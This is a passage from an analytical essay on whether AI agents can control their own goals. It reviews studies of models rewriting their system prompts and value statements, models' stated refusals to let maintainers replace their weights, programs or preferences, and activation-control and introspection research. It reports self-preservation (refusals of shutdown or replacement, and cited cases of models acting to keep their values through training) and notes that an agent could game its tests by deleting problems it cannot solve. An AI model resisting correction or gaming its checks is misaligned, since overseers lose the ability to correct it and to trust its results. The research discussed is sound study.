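A critic can say that none of these agents really controls its goals, because each judges changes to them by a standard it did not choose. Even the Gödel machine, which can rewrite its utility function, adopts a new one only if the change scores better under the current one, and a programmer wrote the first function.

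People do not choose their starting goals either, just as Ruth did not choose to love her children. Beltoft and colleagues point out that political constitutions face a similar "bootstrapping problem", since the authority that would make the founding of a state legitimate cannot exist before the founding. A country can still amend its constitution, including the rules for amending it. Likewise, an unchosen starting point does not prevent a person or a machine from later controlling what they want.

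This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that machines must lack a power people have, but some of the designs still give agents less control than people have. Ruth evolved a brain that can become addicted to nicotine, but evolution does not undo her progress every night. The program used by Liang and colleagues did restore the agent's values before each session, and the Darwin Gödel Machine continues to test every new version. In these systems, the agent did not choose the original standard and cannot change it later.

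People also have more than one standard for judging what they want. Nadia could use her love of painting to weaken her need for approval because she cared about both for their own sake. A Gödel machine that maximises a single quantity has no other standard by which to criticise that goal. A language model trained on the writing of millions of people may be more like Nadia in this respect, if it has acquired several values that can conflict.

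Another difference is that somebody chooses a machine's standard on purpose, perhaps for profit. But parents also choose much of what they teach their children, and a child raised to value thrift can still use that value to curb her taste for expensive shoes. Who chose the standard, and why, affects who should be held responsible for the results more than how much the agent can change its goals.

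Designers often have good reason to prevent an agent from changing the standard used to judge it. If the Darwin Gödel Machine could edit its programming tests, it could score 100% by deleting every problem it couldn't solve.

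## What language models do when they can edit their values

Researchers have also let language models rewrite their own instructions without an outside test to decide which changes to keep. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation) and the tools to fill it in. Four companies had released these models between mid-2024 and late 2025.

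### An empty prompt and the tools to fill it

Each run repeated the same steps:

1. The model reads its current prompt and a note from the previous round.
2. It drafts a new prompt.
3. It holds test conversations with a copy of itself that follows the draft.
4. It writes down what it found, then adopts the draft or throws it away.
5. It starts another round, or declares that no further change would help.

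Stroganov used three instructions. "Freedom" told the model that it had no assigned goal and could do whatever it liked with the tools, or nothing. "Happiness" told it to create a happier version of itself, and "improvement" told it to create a better one, leaving it to decide what "better" meant. Each model ran three times under each instruction, for 54 runs in total. Most runs had a limit of 20 rounds, but the model could stop earlier.

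| Model | Stopped under "freedom" | Under "happiness" | Under "improvement" | Stopped overall | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 44% | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 22% | 44% |
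| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 11% | 4% |

Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds, and it still did not stop. The instruction also mattered, especially for Grok-4 and GPT-5.1, although a technical limit cut off Grok-4's improvement runs after 18 or 19 rounds. Every run adopted at least one new prompt, even under "freedom", where the model could have left the prompt empty. Giving a model editing tools may be a strong hint that it should edit something.

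The models that kept revising made different kinds of changes. GPT-4o mostly swapped words. Between its 49th and 50th prompts, it changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" to "Dynamic", and in its note it described a "remarkable evolution". Grok-4 once added only the words "health literacy" and called the result a genuine step forward. Under "happiness", Gemini-3 Pro invented a character called the Weaver, replaced it with the Gardener because a tapestry does not grow, and then dropped the Gardener because gardeners have to manage things. Three rounds later it brought back the Weaver. Ruth's ranking also cycled when she accepted one demand at a time.

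Claude Opus 4.5 usually stopped because its tests had turned up no clear failures. This resembles Frankfurt's example of checking a sum, where it is reasonable to stop if the results agree. But the models relied on a single conversation for each test, and a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so passing a test gave them less reason to stop than matching sums would. Stroganov searched 631 notes from the improvement runs and found none in which a model allowed for this variation.

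### What the finished prompts have in common

Every model included honesty, clarity and curiosity among its values in at least five of its nine runs, usually from the first prompt onwards. Every model except GPT-4o also included helpfulness in at least five runs; GPT-4o included it in four. No model included deception, power or harm as a value in any prompt.

In 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped all the words it had used for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one happiness prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." GPT-5.1 expanded one of its happiness prompts to 2,813 words, much of it permission to feel glad or to stop striving.

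All of this evidence concerns what the models wrote, not how they behaved. Ruth could put a note on her fridge saying she does not want cigarettes and still want one after lunch. Similarly, a model could write "be honest" in its prompt and keep answering exactly as before.

Stroganov ran one test of behaviour, using questions that five of the models had set for themselves in the improvement runs. Each model answered a question under the old prompt and again under the new one. It then judged, under the old prompt, which answer was better. Stroganov counted the verdict only if it stayed the same when the answers were swapped.

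| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o could not reliably tell its answers apart in any of the 20 comparisons, so rewriting its prompt seems to have had little effect on them. Most of Claude Opus 4.5's successes came from the first prompt it wrote. In this check, each model judged the quality of its own answers, so the results don't show whether any model became more honest or more curious.

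### Whether training steers the edits

Every run began with the same empty prompt and the same tools, so differences between the models must come from chance, their training, or instructions that their companies add and Stroganov could not see.

The Claude models stopped in all 18 of their runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the main pattern. Stroganov also compared the values in each pair of final prompts by dividing the number that appear in both by the number that appear in either. Pairs by the same model averaged 0.59, and pairs by different models averaged 0.48. This difference is modest, but randomly shuffling the model labels almost never produced one as large.

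Stroganov then asked five of the models what they valued, with no system prompt and no editing tools. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. The gap was only 0.03 for Grok-4 and 0.17 for GPT-4o. This suggests that the models wrote down values they already tended to express. But the comparison can't show whether those values came from training or from hidden instructions, which would have affected both the answers and the prompts.

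Training is still the more likely explanation. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 both come from OpenAI and behaved quite differently, so a single set of company rules cannot explain both, though each model could have had its own rules. If training did steer the edits, the models were much like Ruth, who judges her craving by a concern for her health that she never chose. They could edit the prompt but not their weights, which held the dispositions that guided the edits.

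All six models valued honesty and curiosity, but their agreement is weak evidence that reflection leads to those values. Companies train their assistants for similar purposes, so the models might agree because of their training rather than reflection. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six models, also did much of the sorting of statements into values, which further weakens the evidence.

It is also unclear whether any of these edits were second-order control. In the "happiness" and "improvement" runs, the models changed their prompts because someone told them to. The "freedom" runs are closer to second-order control, but a model that has the tools to edit its prompt may do so only because the situation seems to call for it.

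### Value statements and what agents build

Stroganov gave different models the same starting text. In their main experiments, Liang and colleagues instead gave one model, Claude Opus 5, different statements of values to follow while it improved its own programs. This lets them show whether such a statement changes what an agent does.

They based the statements on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, which arranges values in two opposing pairs. Openness to change, which favours bold departures, opposes conservation, which favours proven methods, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence. Two more groups of agents served as controls, one of which read that it had no values while the other read irrelevant text of about the same length. Each group had ten runs on each of six programming tasks.

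To compare two groups, Liang and colleagues used a measure called Cliff's delta:

δ = P(a run from group A scores higher) − P(a run from group B scores higher)

Comparing ten runs of A with ten runs of B gives 100 pairs, and δ is the share of pairs A wins minus the share B wins. If A wins 80 and B wins 20, δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Openness beat no values by 0.6 on a contest problem about drawing a polygon, and by 0.38 across all six tasks. Conservation (−0.27) and self-transcendence (−0.16) did worse than no values across the six tasks. Self-enhancement and the irrelevant text made no clear difference.

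The statements also changed how the agents solved problems. On the polygon task, every openness agent ended up with a program that either searched freely over small cells or used a related method called graph cuts, while every conservation agent kept to a method that worked column by column. Each of the ten openness runs scored higher than all ten conservation runs.

Values mattered less when the task left fewer choices open. In the number puzzle 2048, the gap between the best and worst groups was 1.81 standard deviations when agents could rewrite the whole program, and 0.70 when they could only adjust the settings of a fixed one. The effect of values also depended on the model. On the polygon task, the advantage of openness over conservation remained with Claude Sonnet, a cheaper model, but disappeared with Claude Haiku, which is cheaper still.

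A few lines of text can therefore change an agent's behaviour, which Stroganov's prompts alone could not show. But the change may be as shallow as that of a programmer who tries bolder ideas because her new manager likes them, and who might return to her old habits as soon as the manager leaves.

### Letting the agents rewrite their values

Liang and colleagues also ran the polygon task without restoring the original values before each session, so any edits agents made to their values carried over to the next one. The safety rules stayed fixed.

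| Starting values | Average score with fixed values | Average score with editable values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Irrelevant text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 60,383 | 20,391 |

The gap shrank to about a third of its size. The openness group did significantly worse and the conservation group significantly better, while the other groups showed no clear change. Agents that started with the best values for the task lost part of their advantage by editing them. The average across all six groups barely changed, from about 548,000 to 546,000, so the freedom to edit did not help the agents overall.

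One explanation is that the agents returned to the model's trained habits. All the agents ran on the same model, and the two extreme groups moved towards the score of agents that had started with no values. Another is that the agents turned their values into working notes. On a first reading of the revised statements, Liang and colleagues found that most had become highly specific to the task and tended to grow to several times their original length. An agent that began with "prefer bold changes" and added thirty lines about polygons might attend less to the opening line. Both explanations could be true, and the starting values kept some influence, since the conservation group still finished last.

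The task supplied the goal, a high score, and the values were advice on how to reach it. Bostrom expects agents to revise their subgoals freely, so this result does not contradict the argument that a rational agent will protect its goals. The result also comes from only one task, with ten runs for each group, and nobody tested whether the rewritten values would carry over to another task.

### What models prefer after learning what they are

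In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked models whether they would object to someone else changing them, which neither of the experiments above did. They first trained five versions of each of five openly available models. One version learned to describe itself as its weights, another as the program currently running, and the others as their model family, their goal or their preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short questions and answers, and used another model to check that none of the answers expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement.

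Hao and Ho then described a maintainer who wanted to replace or end one of these five things and needed the model's approval. The replacement would do the job equally well. The table shows the average of the five models' refusal rates.

| Proposed change | Refusals by untrained models | By versions that identify with the thing at stake | By the other four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace and delete the weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
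| End the running program | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| End the model family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Replace the goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Replace the preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

Here "untrained" means only without this extra training. Learning to identify with something made the models more protective of it in the top three rows. It did not in the bottom two, where the untrained models already refused almost every proposal to replace their preferences, so there was hardly any room for an increase.

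Hao and Ho report a rise of 24 percentage points for preferences over the untrained models. Their detailed results do not support that comparison, but 24 points is the difference between 91% and 67%. Learning some other self-description had a larger effect on this question, making models more willing to give up their preferences. Versions that identified with their model family refused to do so only 41% of the time.

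These answers are stated meta-preferences, and lessons that contained no preferences were enough to change them. Something similar may happen to people. For example, a woman who starts to think of herself as a non-smoker may feel differently when someone offers her a cigarette. But Hao and Ho chose the self-descriptions, so the models had no control over the change.

A refusal is also weak evidence that a model is attached to its preferences. Hao and Ho asked the five untrained models whether to give a successor their current preferences or different ones, and the models chose the current ones 98% of the time. When asked the same question about an unrelated system's successor, four of the models kept that system's preferences in at least 98% of their answers, and the fifth did so in 88%. The models may just favour leaving things as they are when nobody gives a reason to change them. When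 models had to pick three of six things to carry over to a new deployment, the versions that identified with their preferences ranked those preferences first only about 5% of the time.

All the choices were hypothetical. The models had no tools and no access to their own weights, and their answers had no effect. What they said they would do may differ from what they would actually do. Hao and Ho do cite other experiments in which models acted to prevent training from removing their values.

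### Thinking about aquariums on request

Editing a prompt, the text a model reads, is an indirect form of control. More direct control would act on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Activations change with every word, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models could control their activations on request. A model had to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. Lindsey had already recorded the activation pattern for the word "aquariums" and could measure how strongly it appeared as the model copied the sentence.

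The pattern was stronger when the model was told to think about aquariums than when it was told not to. Even when the model was told not to, the pattern was usually stronger than those for words nobody had mentioned, much as people find it hard not to think of something on command. In newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the pattern had faded by the network's last layer, so it had almost no effect on the words the model wrote.

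The difference was much smaller or absent when Lindsey told the model "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums", so the mention of aquariums alone does not explain the result. But when Lindsey promised the model a reward for thinking about aquariums, this worked about as well as a direct instruction.

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted a technique called neurofeedback, in which people watch a reading of their own brain activity and learn to raise or lower it. They showed Llama and Qwen models a series of sentences about good and bad behaviour, each with a label of 0 or 1. The labels came from the model's own activations. For each sentence, the researchers computed a score

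*s* = *w* · *h*

where *h* is the model's average activation over the sentence and *w* is a direction that the researchers had picked out. High scores got one label and low scores the other. The model then had to imitate one of the labels.

The researchers measured success by the difference between the average scores for the two labels, divided by the scores' standard deviation. If the scores averaged 5 when the model imitated one label and 3 when it imitated the other, with a standard deviation of 4, the effect would be (5 − 3) ÷ 4 = 0.5. In one version of the task, the model wrote its own sentence. In another, the researchers supplied a random sentence, and the model had to shift its activations while processing it. The models had some success at both, but much less when they could not choose the words. They did best when the direction *w* tracked whether the behaviour in a sentence was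 moral.

A model that writes its own sentence can raise its score by describing a kind act, which is indirect control, like raising one's heart rate by running upstairs. The version with supplied sentences is closer to direct control, but Lindsey notes that the shift could come from the model preparing to write a suitable sentence before the researchers supplied a different one. The aquarium test has a similar weakness, although Lindsey told the models that they did not have to write about aquariums.

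### Whether the models are monitoring themselves

Both papers also claim that models can detect some of their own internal states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the evidence for this is insufficient. In their view, a model must not be able to pass a test of introspection by looking only at the input. The test must also show that the model represents its own states, because every computation in a network uses internal states but doesn't necessarily represent them.

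In one of Ji-An and colleagues' tasks, models predicted the label of a new sentence. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier using only the words of the sentence could predict many of these labels as well as the models did. They also scrambled the moral labels before computing *w* for the direction that tracked morality, so that *w* no longer matched anything meaningful in the text. The models' accuracy then fell almost to what they would have scored by always guessing the more common label. The models may therefore have been judging the sentences rather than their own activations. Singh and colleagues add that the results on control could likewise reflect the ordinary ability to control what one writes. This explanation is convincing for the sentences the models wrote themselves, but less complete for those the researchers supplied.

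In the main test of introspection, Lindsey added the pattern for a concept directly to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. Singh and colleagues could not examine that model's activations, so they ran a related test on four open models. They added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, and the models often reported an injection in that condition too. The models may have detected that something was odd without detecting what had happened inside them.

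Singh and colleagues cite a related argument by Lederman and Mahowald (2026) that models notice an anomaly but cannot identify the injected concept. They think behaviour alone will not settle the matter and researchers need to find a separate monitoring process inside the network. They describe work by Macar and colleagues (2026) as a first step towards finding one.

This dispute has limited bearing on control. Lindsey accepts that the aquarium test may not require introspection at all, and people often change wants they understand poorly. Ruth did not need to know which receptors in her brain respond to nicotine, but she had to notice her craving. Similarly, a model that could not detect its own wants would find it hard to choose which to change.

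### Why a thought is not a want

If the billionaire had offered Ruth the prize for thinking about the tonic at midnight instead of for wanting it, she would have won easily. People can bring many things to mind for a reward, but they don't start wanting them that way. Thinking about aquariums for a promised reward is just as easy for people, so the models' success at it is little evidence of whether they could have wanted aquariums for a reward.

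A desire also comes with tendencies to act. Someone who wants an aquarium looks at fish in shop windows, asks what tanks cost, and may give up a holiday to buy one. Lindsey measured a pattern that lasted while the model copied a sentence, but did not test whether the model would later choose aquariums over anything else. A pattern that tracks morality is also different from a wish to be good, since a novelist can think hard about cruelty without becoming cruel.

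Control over representations could still help an agent control what it wants. On Watzl's account, Christina can walk past the pastry shop because she can turn her attention away from the cookies, which may briefly weaken her desire for one. A model might similarly weaken a tendency by representing something else, but none of these studies tested this.

A more direct experiment would start from a model's choices. Suppose a model picks short tasks over long ones four times out of five. Researchers could ask whether it would rather be more patient and, if so, let it edit its notes or prompt, or produce examples for its own further training. They would then check what it chose in new sessions, whether its other choices had changed, and whether it could repeat the change after they undid it. If it chose long tasks only while a reminder stayed in its prompt, that would still be a kind of control,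 much like a drug that reduces craving only while the patient takes it.
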